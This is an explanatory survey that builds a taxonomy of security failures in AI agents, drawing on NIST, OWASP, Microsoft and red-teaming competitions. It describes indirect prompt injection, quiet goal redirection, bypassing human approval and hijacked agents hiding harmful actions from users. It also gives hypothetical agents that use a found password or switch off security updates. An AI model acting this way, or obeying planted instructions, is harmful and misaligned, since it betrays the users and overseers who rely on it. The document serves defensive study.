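# Security failure modes of AI agents and AI-enabled systems: a taxonomy

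## What an AI agent is and what counts as a security failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and some information about its surroundings, the model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result so that the model can choose again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, install updates and sort mail. Because these models can act, they can cause damage, and in quite different ways. An outsider may plant text that takes control of the agent, or tamper with a component that the agent relies on. An agent may break into a system that nobody asked it to enter. People may also use the same models to attack other people's computers, including some who could not have managed the attack alone. A taxonomy has to separate these failures because a defence against one may not work against another.

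Official definitions of an agent are similar. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. A tool is a function that the model can call to act outside itself, for example by sending a message or running code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also counts outside data sources, memory and planning as parts of an agent. It adds that some agents create sub-agents.

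For security purposes, an agent differs from a chatbot because its failures carry over into actions and later decisions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, points out that many failures of a plain language model stop at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. In an agent, a bad input distorts the model's reasoning, which leads to a tool call that changes something in the world. The agent then treats the changed world as new evidence for its next decision.

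### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from a system message, a list of the available tools and their descriptions, the developer's instructions, some facts about the computer on which the agent is working, and finally the user's message. The software converts this text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model processes, and the model generates more tokens in reply. Everything available to the model at that moment is its context. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both input and output.

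The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. Because the model can only produce text, it names the tool and supplies the details, and the surrounding program runs it. The program then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. When the user writes again, the program sends the earlier messages and tool results along with the new request. If the history grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it.

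Suppose a company gives an office assistant agent access to an employee's mail and files and to a web browser, and the employee asks it to find a supplier's latest quote and enter the figure in the budget. The model calls the mail search, which adds the text of the supplier's message to the context. It then opens the attachment, which adds that text too, and calls the tool that writes to the spreadsheet. The context now holds the company's instructions, the employee's request and several pages written by someone outside the company, one after the other.

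The possible harm depends on the agent's tools and credentials. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves the caller's identity to a service. Agents use keys and tokens to log in to services and to one another, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that anyone who steals one can act under the agent's name. A sandbox limits the harm by blocking a program's access to most files and network addresses, but it may not cover all of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in tool for running commands on the computer. Tools from other sources, including those that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to external tools and data, have to supply their own protections.

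### Why the model has no built-in boundary

Older software has a version of this problem called SQL injection, which has been around for nearly thirty years. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can add a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input to the database separately, as data, so the database engine cannot execute it whatever it contains.

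In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that language models will ever have such a cure. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model may follow it as an instruction instead of treating it as data.

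Prompt injection, as this has been called since 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the system, and indirect when the text sits in content that the system reads, like the CV. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that the user is often the victim of indirect injection. Like David C, they blame the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, but they liken this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a comparison David C considers dangerous. The flaw is much the same in both cases, but developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, and there may never be an equivalent for prompt injection.

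Developers do label the text in a prompt. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the roles are ranked: system, then developer, then user, then assistant. But a model has to learn to respect these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of them. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifier could learn only the label's own effect. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifier still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model. This means that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends largely on how a passage sounds. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters,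 and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

Ordinary models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and other researchers are trying to add one. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the model's architecture and measures separation on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the input data. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

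A trust boundary is any point where data or authority passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Baek and colleagues place these boundaries between an agent and humans, other agents, tools and services, and its wider environment. In conventional software, a programmer can put a reliable check at each boundary, but in an agent, text from any of these sources can enter the same context, and the model that reads it also chooses how to use the company's credentials.

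The result is a confused deputy, the old term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges persuades to act on their behalf. This can happen without hidden text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical case of an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's machines. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its own permissions allow both. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

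### Security failure and ordinary error

NIST defines a security incident as an occurrence that puts at risk the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that violates security policy. Confidentiality fails when someone gets information they have no right to see. Integrity fails when someone changes data or the system's behaviour without authority. Availability fails when the people who rely on a system cannot use it.

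Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of the system under attack, so they don't cover the use of an AI system to harm others. If a criminal gets a model to help with a break-in, the loss falls on a third party rather than on the company that runs the model. Vassilev and colleagues partly fill this gap by adding misuse as an attacker's goal, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. Some attackers will face no such restrictions, so it is safer to define a security failure of an AI system more broadly, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or the use of the system against others.

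A security failure in an AI agent is best defined as one in which a security property fails or the agent exceeds its authority, whether or not an adversary caused it. An assistant that misreads a supplier's quote and enters the wrong figure in a budget it is allowed to edit, without anyone interfering, has made an ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such inaccuracy, along with other failures "outside the context of adversarial use", but requiring an adversary is too narrow a test for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require a restart, which leaves the system vulnerable even though nobody attacked it. NIST likewise counts the behaviour of uncompromised models among the risks if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

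Some cases are hard to classify under that test. If the assistant sends the quote to someone who shares the intended recipient's surname, confidentiality is lost, and NIST's definition would cover the event. But a tired clerk could make the same mistake, so it reveals little about AI. It is an incident for the company's data protection officer and falls outside the classes that follow.

### Five classes

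The classes sort failures by the part the AI plays.

1. Hijacking: an attacker takes over what an agent does, most often by indirect prompt injection.
2. Compromised dependencies and integrations: an attacker tampers with something the system relies on. A dependency is a component inside the system, such as a code package, a model, a dataset or a skill (a reusable package of instructions and files for one kind of task). An integration is a live connection to an outside service.
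3. Undirected attack: an agent attacks others with no attacker directing it.
4. Use as an attack tool: a person deliberately uses a model or an agent to attack someone else.
5. Spread of offensive capability: AI brings attacks within reach of people who lacked the skill for them.

The spread of offensive capability is a property of a population of attackers rather than a fault in any one system, so nobody could find it by inspecting a model or reading one incident's logs. The evidence has to come from how many people attack, how skilled they are, and how much uplift they get, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. The use of AI as an attack tool could grow a great deal without this spread if only experts used it.

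NIST's request for information covers injection, poisoned data, backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) and the conduct of uncompromised models. It excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. That scope is reasonable for securing an agent, but defending a network against other people's agents also requires considering the remaining classes.

Any of the five could affect the office assistant. In a hijacking, the supplier's message contains text that directs the assistant to forward the employee's correspondence to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The tests in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* follow this pattern. An agent with a legitimate task encounters data that steers it towards a malicious one, such as sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger. Some of the attacks came from a red team, a group that attacks a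 system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.

In a compromised integration, the attacker has broken into the service that connects the assistant to the employee's calendar and copies whatever passes through it. The supplier's message may be legitimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that tools can send instructions back to the model, and when a tampered service does this, the compromise is harder to distinguish from hijacking.

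An undirected attack might begin when the assistant can't log in to the supplier's website to get a document the employee wants. It finds somebody else's password in an old message and uses it, though neither the employee nor any outsider asked it to. The agent that switched off updates is a milder case, since it weakened only its owner's defences.

When the assistant is used as an attack tool, it does exactly what its user wants. For example, a dishonest employee might have it write a convincing false invoice for each customer and send it.

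The assistant itself may still work perfectly as offensive capability spreads, but the company would notice more hostile mail from outside, and the mail would be better written. People would also try to break into its servers using zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) that they could never have found without help.

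## How published classifications sort the failures

Companies, standards bodies and academics have published classifications of AI security failures, but few divide them the way the five classes do. Some sort attacks by what the attacker wants, others by the technique, the weakness in the product or the mechanism that makes the attack work. The supplier's message that hijacks the office assistant is indirect prompt injection when classified by method, a hijacked goal when classified by its effect on the agent, and a breach of confidentiality when classified by the damage. All three labels are correct, so anyone who adds up entries from several classifications will count the same attack more than once.

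### Goals and techniques

According to the OECD's summary, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by whether it is aimed at availability, integrity or privacy, by what the attacker can do and reach, and by how much the attacker knows about the way the model learns. Their taxonomy covers generative models and agents as well as predictive AI, which classifies or scores things. Predictive systems include spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors, which companies ran for years before they had agents.

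NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive AI into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, for example by rewording a fraudulent message until it gets past a filter. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Privacy attacks extract confidential information, such as details about people in the training data. All three also apply to generative AI, for which the taxonomy adds a fourth category, misuse.

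The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that writes security guidance for developers, also separates evasion from prompt injection. Its *Input threats* describes evasion as bypassing a decision and prompt injection as manipulating a generative system's behaviour. A malware scanner that passes a hostile file has been evaded but not hijacked, because it has made one wrong decision and doesn't go on to carry out the attacker's orders. Evasion can still lead to hijacking. If a company filters its assistant's input for injected instructions, an attacker who evades the filter can then hijack the assistant.

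MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, sorts attacks on AI systems by technique in its ATLAS catalogue, as its older ATT&CK catalogue does for attacks on computer networks in general. ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations put together in 2020. A tactic in ATLAS is something the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as access to the model, and a technique is a way of getting it. *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, the Japanese translation of an OWASP entry, cross-references ATLAS techniques for stealing information through a model's query interface, denying service to its users and running up the owner's bill.

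An attack usually combines several techniques. ATLAS helps an analyst reconstruct an incident step by step, but it doesn't give the whole incident a single label. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), account for the order of steps by dividing the attacker's goals into enablers and outcomes. Gaining privileges, planting a lasting foothold and tampering with a supplier's component are enablers, because they help the attacker do something else. Data theft, fraud and wasted resources are outcomes. On this view, an incident can be both a supply-chain attack and a data theft, since the tampering may have been how the attacker got access to the data.

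### Lists for developers and testers

OWASP publishes two top-ten lists for AI. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that one list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the other treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Each entry in both lists is a risk that a developer should deal with.

OWASP (2026) updated its list for language-model applications in August, drawing on hundreds of experts and thousands of incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

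Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Unbounded consumption means letting people use the model without limit, which can overload the service or use up the budget. Hidden context is anything the model receives that the user is not supposed to see, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical form many systems use to index documents so that the model can look them up.

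The entries describe different kinds of problem, so one incident can fall under several. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault that lets an attack do more damage, and disclosure of sensitive information is a result. When the office assistant obeys the supplier's message and forwards the employee's mail, the incident involves all three. A developer can still work down the list, but its ranking mixes attacks, design faults and results.

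The list for agents came out in December 2025. OWASP (2025) collected input from over 100 people, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. OWASP links entries to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made an AI assistant leak data. The definitions here condense those in summaries by Microsoft, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*:

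1. Agent goal hijack: injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses legitimate tools in unsafe ways, for instance after reading manipulated output.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: someone exploits the credentials or authority that the agent has inherited.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a third party's agent, tool, plugin, registry or update channel is unsafe.
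5. Unexpected code execution: crafted inputs lead the agent to write or run harmful code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false or hostile content gets into what the agent stores or reads.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: agents accept messages from one another without adequate protection.
8. Cascading failures: one agent's error spreads through a whole workflow.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people approve something unsafe because they trust the agent's output too much.
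10. Rogue agents: compromised or malicious agents depart from their intended goals and act like hostile insiders.

Microsoft's taxonomy, first published in April 2025, divided the failure modes of AI agents into security failures, which damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agent system, and safety failures, which harm users or society, for example by serving some groups worse than others. Microsoft also marked each failure as novel, if it occurs only in agents, or existing, if other AI systems have it too. It classed attacks on the messages between agents as novel and bias as existing. Microsoft drew on tests of its own agents and interviews with other developers, and in much of the first version it tried to anticipate problems.

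Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories in June 2026 and gives four reasons for the revision. Open-source agents had spread faster than anyone could secure them, and an audit of one popular framework, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its January launch. MCP had become the de facto standard, and researchers and vendors had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP software during 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had gone into commercial use. Finally, Microsoft's red team had spent a year attacking working agents and had confirmed some of the original predictions and refuted others.

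Three of the additions describe how an attacker can reach the agent. In agentic supply chain compromise, a third-party component carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour, so a scanner looking for malicious code may miss them. MCP and plugin abuse exploits the trust built into those protocols, for example when a hostile server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one. A visual attack targets an agent that works through a screen, using content that looks harmless to a person.

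The other four concern what an attacker does with the agent or learns from it. Goal hijacking uses instructions that seem to belong to the agent's task to change its final goal, without taking over the agent completely. In session context contamination, information planted early in a long session biases later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims an identity or permission it lacks and the agent in charge accepts the claim. In capability disclosure, an agent reveals its tools, its prompt structure or the rules that trigger human approval. Microsoft's testers often needed that information for their most damaging attacks, and could often get it by asking.

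These categories overlap. A poisoned tool description from a public registry is both a supply chain compromise and an abuse of MCP, and it is also goal hijacking if it changes the agent's goal. The overlap does little harm in a checklist for red teams, one of the uses Microsoft recommends, because testing the same weakness twice takes little extra effort, but it would be a serious fault in a system for counting incidents.

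### Reviews of the research

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) set out to count malicious attacks on agents in their review, *Agents of Chaos*. They screened 186 papers, advisories and incident reports available by July 2026, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. They sorted the attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that decided each attack's success, and recorded the attacker's objective, the entry point and the damage separately.

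| Class | What defines it | Attacks | Share of attacks | Sources covering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | Manipulation of a tool's description or interface | 70 | 24.65% | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | Confusion of instructions with data | 57 | 20.07% | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | A compromised reusable component | 51 | 17.96% | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Hostile content in stored memory or a document index | 34 | 11.97% | 21 |
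| Computer-use and coding agents | Exploitation of an agent's control of a computer or code | 24 | 8.45% | 10 |
| Backdoors | Hidden behaviour that a trigger activates | 19 | 6.69% | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | Spread or interaction between agents | 18 | 6.34% | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | Interference with how the agent sets goals or divides up a task | 11 | 3.87% | 4 |

Prompt injection ranks first by number of sources, but tool attacks rank first by number of distinct attacks. A source that covers prompt injection contributes 1.5 distinct attacks of that kind on average, while one that covers tool attacks contributes more than three. The difference comes partly from the rule for splitting attacks. Instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a document can count as one attack if they exploit the same confusion, but a different point of entry counts as a new attack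 if it changes the process.

Baek and colleagues describe each threat by four attributes, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, rather than assigning it to a single class. S is the surface affected, such as the agent's reasoning, memory or tools. B is the trust boundary through which the threat enters or spreads. P is the property violated, which may be confidentiality, availability, human oversight, physical safety, or one of four kinds of integrity (that of the agent's goals, knowledge, actions or trust in others). A is the architecture in which the threat has been tested, from a single agent to several kinds of team. A threat can have more than one value for each attribute.

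For the hijacked office assistant, the surfaces would be reasoning and tools, the boundary would be between the agent and its environment, the properties would include goal integrity and confidentiality, and the architecture would be a single agent. This makes the attack easy to compare with one that enters the same way but corrupts the assistant's memory instead. However, the four attributes don't record the order of events, such as whether the memory changed before or after the mail went out. Truong-Le and colleagues do distinguish when an attacker inserts something from when it takes effect, which is useful when the two are weeks apart.

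Baek and colleagues mapped 32 families of threat in this way. Of the 66 studies they surveyed, they then selected 22 that had attacked a real agent system and released at least some code, data or other material. Sixteen of the 22 tested single agents and six tested groups. Most of the attacks involved prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), memory poisoning or tools. Few tests covered human oversight or compromise across sessions. A threat can therefore appear in every taxonomy with little experimental evidence for it.

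The attribute that records which property was violated also keeps two findings from seeming to contradict each other. One of the 22 studies, AiTM, attacked the messages between agents and found that agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. Another, MAMA, measured how much invented personal data leaked between agents and found that chains were among the arrangements that leaked least. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but AiTM tested whether an attacker could redirect the group and MAMA tested confidentiality, so neither result shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

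### How the categories fit the five classes

The table matches the main categories of six schemes to the classes. ATLAS is missing because its techniques are steps that may occur in attacks of any class. The spread of offensive capability has no column because none of the schemes has a category for it.

| Scheme | Hijacking | Compromised dependencies and integrations | Undirected attack | Use as an attack tool | Outside the classes, or across several |
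|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injection through outside content; memory poisoning; goal hijacking; inter-agent trust escalation; visual attacks; session context contamination | Agentic supply chain compromise; MCP and plugin abuse | No dedicated category | No dedicated category | Capability disclosure; bypass of human approval; safety failures such as bias |
| OWASP, agents | Goal hijack; memory and context poisoning; insecure inter-agent communication | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Rogue agents, in part | No dedicated category | Tool misuse; privilege abuse; code execution; cascading failures; human-agent trust exploitation |
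| OWASP, language-model applications | Prompt injection | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | Excessive agency, in part | No dedicated category | Information disclosure; unbounded consumption; misinformation; hidden context exposure; vector weaknesses; improper output handling |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoning; supply chain attacks | No dedicated category | Misuse, in part | Evasion; privacy attacks |
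| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection; memory poisoning; multi-agent attacks; computer-use and coding agents; goal and planning manipulation | Tool and MCP attacks; skills and supply chain; backdoors | Out of scope | Out of scope | None |
| Baek and colleagues | Instruction hijacking; memory poisoning; spread between agents | Compromised components; poisoned tools; impersonated services | Strategic misalignment and reward hacking, in part | Jailbreaks, in part | Extraction of prompts and policies; resource exhaustion; weakened oversight |

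Under this approximate grouping, 144 of the 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues found are hijackings, and the other 140 come through dependencies or integrations.

Model extraction does not fit any of the five classes. The attacker sends a model a large number of queries and uses the answers to build a copy that behaves like it. The original still works normally, nobody has taken it over, and no outside party is attacked, but the owner loses the secrecy of a valuable model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* classifies this theft as excessive use because it depends on the owner allowing so many queries, whereas OWASP's *Input threats* lists model theft under its own heading. Baek and colleagues leave out extraction unless it exploits something specific to agents. Like evasion, it is a security failure of an AI-enabled system, but it belongs in a broader taxonomy.

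Undirected attack fits the published classifications poorly for a different reason. The category that seems closest, OWASP's rogue agents, covers agents that are "compromised or malicious", in the wording that Palo Alto Networks reproduces. The assistant that finds an old password and logs in to the supplier's website may be neither; it may only be persistent. Baek and colleagues likewise don't treat misalignment in general as an attack. They include misaligned behaviour only where an adversary has induced it, someone has implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure.

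Most of these schemes treat AI as the target. Microsoft's definition of a security failure requires damage to the agent system itself, and Truong-Le and colleagues include only attacks that affect an agent or are meant to. Partial exceptions include NIST's misuse category and the fraud goal in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, which covers using an agent to write scam messages. But when a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the record normally belongs in threat intelligence, the study of who attacks, how and with what tools. Frameworks in that field describe the attacker's behaviour. The best known is ATT&CK, whose basic design predates AI agents.

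An undirected attack fits poorly into both the taxonomies and threat intelligence. A taxonomy of attacks on agents may leave it out because the AI is not the target, and an intelligence analyst has no human attacker to identify.

### Why a share of papers is not a frequency

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the literature, not how common the attacks are in practice. Researchers publish what is new and what they can demonstrate, so a recent standard such as MCP attracts a lot of work, while one more example of an ordinary injection does not merit a paper. Each of their 284 entries also counts once, whether the attack was seen in the wild, worked in a sandbox or exists only on paper, so an attack that hit a thousand companies would count the same as one that has never happened. Measuring real frequency would require the number of agents in use and the number of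 attacks on them over some period, which a literature review does not provide.

Incident databases get closer, but they have their own bias. For its 2026 list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the final ranking gave an expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the expert vote but near the top by incidents.

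OWASP says few successful prompt injections reach a public database because companies fight them hard. That may be true, but the count would also be low if experts had overrated the danger, or if victims had no reason to report an attack that left no product flaw to patch. Microsoft's red-team results give some support to the experts. Over a year of testing, injection through outside content remained the most reliable way into an agent, although the weakness testers exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed. These results don't measure how often criminals try such attacks, because they come from skilled testers working on agents they were given.

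## Hijacking through content the agent reads

Microsoft's testers found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way into an agent. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer because the agent already has it. The attacker only has to place hostile text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads during its normal work. The model then takes the text as an instruction, and the program around the model carries out the resulting action with the user's authority. Blocking any of these steps stops the attack, and defences differ mainly in which step they try to block.

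### From planted text to action

Planting the text takes little effort, because agents read a lot that strangers write. Anyone can email the office assistant, review a product or comment on a public software project. The attacker may not know which agent will read the text, or when. The log of an agent's session may record when it read the text but not who planted it weeks earlier.

The attack doesn't need a software bug. Ye and colleagues found that models confuse roles, so an assistant can treat a sentence in a supplier's email somewhat like a request from the employee. The assistant then acts as a confused deputy, using a valid credential to open a mailbox that the supplier could not have opened.

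A hijacked agent can hide the attack from the user, because it also writes the report on its own work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) points out that users tend to see only the final reply, and that the logs of tool calls are too long and complex for people to check effectively. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to look for urgent email. An injection in a marketing message gets the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

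### Takeover and quiet redirection

In a full takeover, the agent abandons the user's task and works for the attacker. Microsoft's goal hijacking category covers less noticeable attacks, in which the agent seems to continue the assigned task.

If the supplier's message makes the office assistant send the employee's correspondence to a stranger, that action has nothing to do with the budget, and a rule against mailing unknown addresses would stop it. The message could instead tell the assistant to disregard an earlier, lower quote. The assistant would then search the mail, open the attachment and write to the spreadsheet, as the employee asked, but enter the wrong number. A monitor that looks for out-of-place actions would not detect this. If the message gave a false price with no instruction attached, it would be ordinary fraud.

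Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor instead. Their results therefore apply more to redirection, while NIST's tests, in which an agent may send all the user's files to an outsider, are closer to takeover.

Microsoft would classify the supplier's message about the lower quote as goal hijacking, but Truong-Le and colleagues would call it injection because they classify attacks by mechanism. Counts of "goal" attacks are therefore not comparable across the two taxonomies.

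### Agents that operate a screen or write code

Some agents work through a graphical interface. A program sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with mouse movements and keystrokes. Advertisements and comments from strangers reach the model in the same picture as the rest of the page. The visual attacks Microsoft describes exploit the difference between what a person notices and what a model reads. For example, an attacker may put instructions inside an image or in text too small for a person to see.

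Coding agents read software repositories. Besides code, these contain comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, many of which come from outsiders on a public project. A coding agent can also run commands, often with all the privileges of the developer who started it. A successful injection can therefore corrupt the code and also give the attacker access to the developer's machine and every service the developer can reach.

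### What the tests measured

NIST published its main experiments on hijacking in January 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task. All the tests used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

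The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against this model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the same model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not been written for. A low success rate for existing attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a real attacker would also look for new ones.

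CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but this is a poor measure of expected damage because the tasks varied widely in both success rate and severity. Getting the agent to download and run a hostile script worked often, and it is among the most damaging tasks because it allows further attacks. Stealing files worked less often, though one success could do a company far more damage than an unwanted email.

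The largest published test is a three-week public competition on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Participants controlled one piece of content, such as a message, a file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it.

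Participants hijacked every model at least once and succeeded 8,648 times in all, which is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants thought good enough to submit for judging. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. Agents that call tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, followed by screen agents at 3.13% and coding agents at 2.51%. But participants hijacked Gemini in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen, and Opus was also more vulnerable when operating a screen than when calling tools.

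These rates are hard to apply to real attacks because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a criminal would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability within a single turn. However, two features of the scoring lower the rates. The total includes rough drafts that participants tried once and dropped, and for most attacks, success required concealment as well as harm. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. A victim whose agent has leaked a file may not care much whether the agent disclosed the leak.

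More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between models' scores on a science exam and their resistance to hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

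After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to develop the attack against a strong one.

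### Results for newer models

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, and Gray Swan has since opened a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. Testing complete products matters because the program around the model can make an attack easier or harder.

OpenAI has used attacks from the earlier rounds as a benchmark. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 of them for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows these results alongside two sets from Anthropic that VentureBeat reported earlier that year. The OpenAI and Anthropic results come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

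| Model | What the agent did | Safeguards around the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operated a screen | No | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operated a screen | Yes | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrote code in a restricted environment | No | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Used a browser | No | 31.5% per try |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Used a browser | Yes | 0.5% per try |
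| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, screen and tool tasks | Not specified | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, screen and tool tasks | Yes | 8.5% within 15 |

Astra's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, so it is a much better result than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition. But the attacks used to test Astra date from April 2026 or earlier and were written to beat other models. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 was harsher because, according to VentureBeat, it used an adaptive attacker. NIST's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that Astra would do worse against attacks designed for it.

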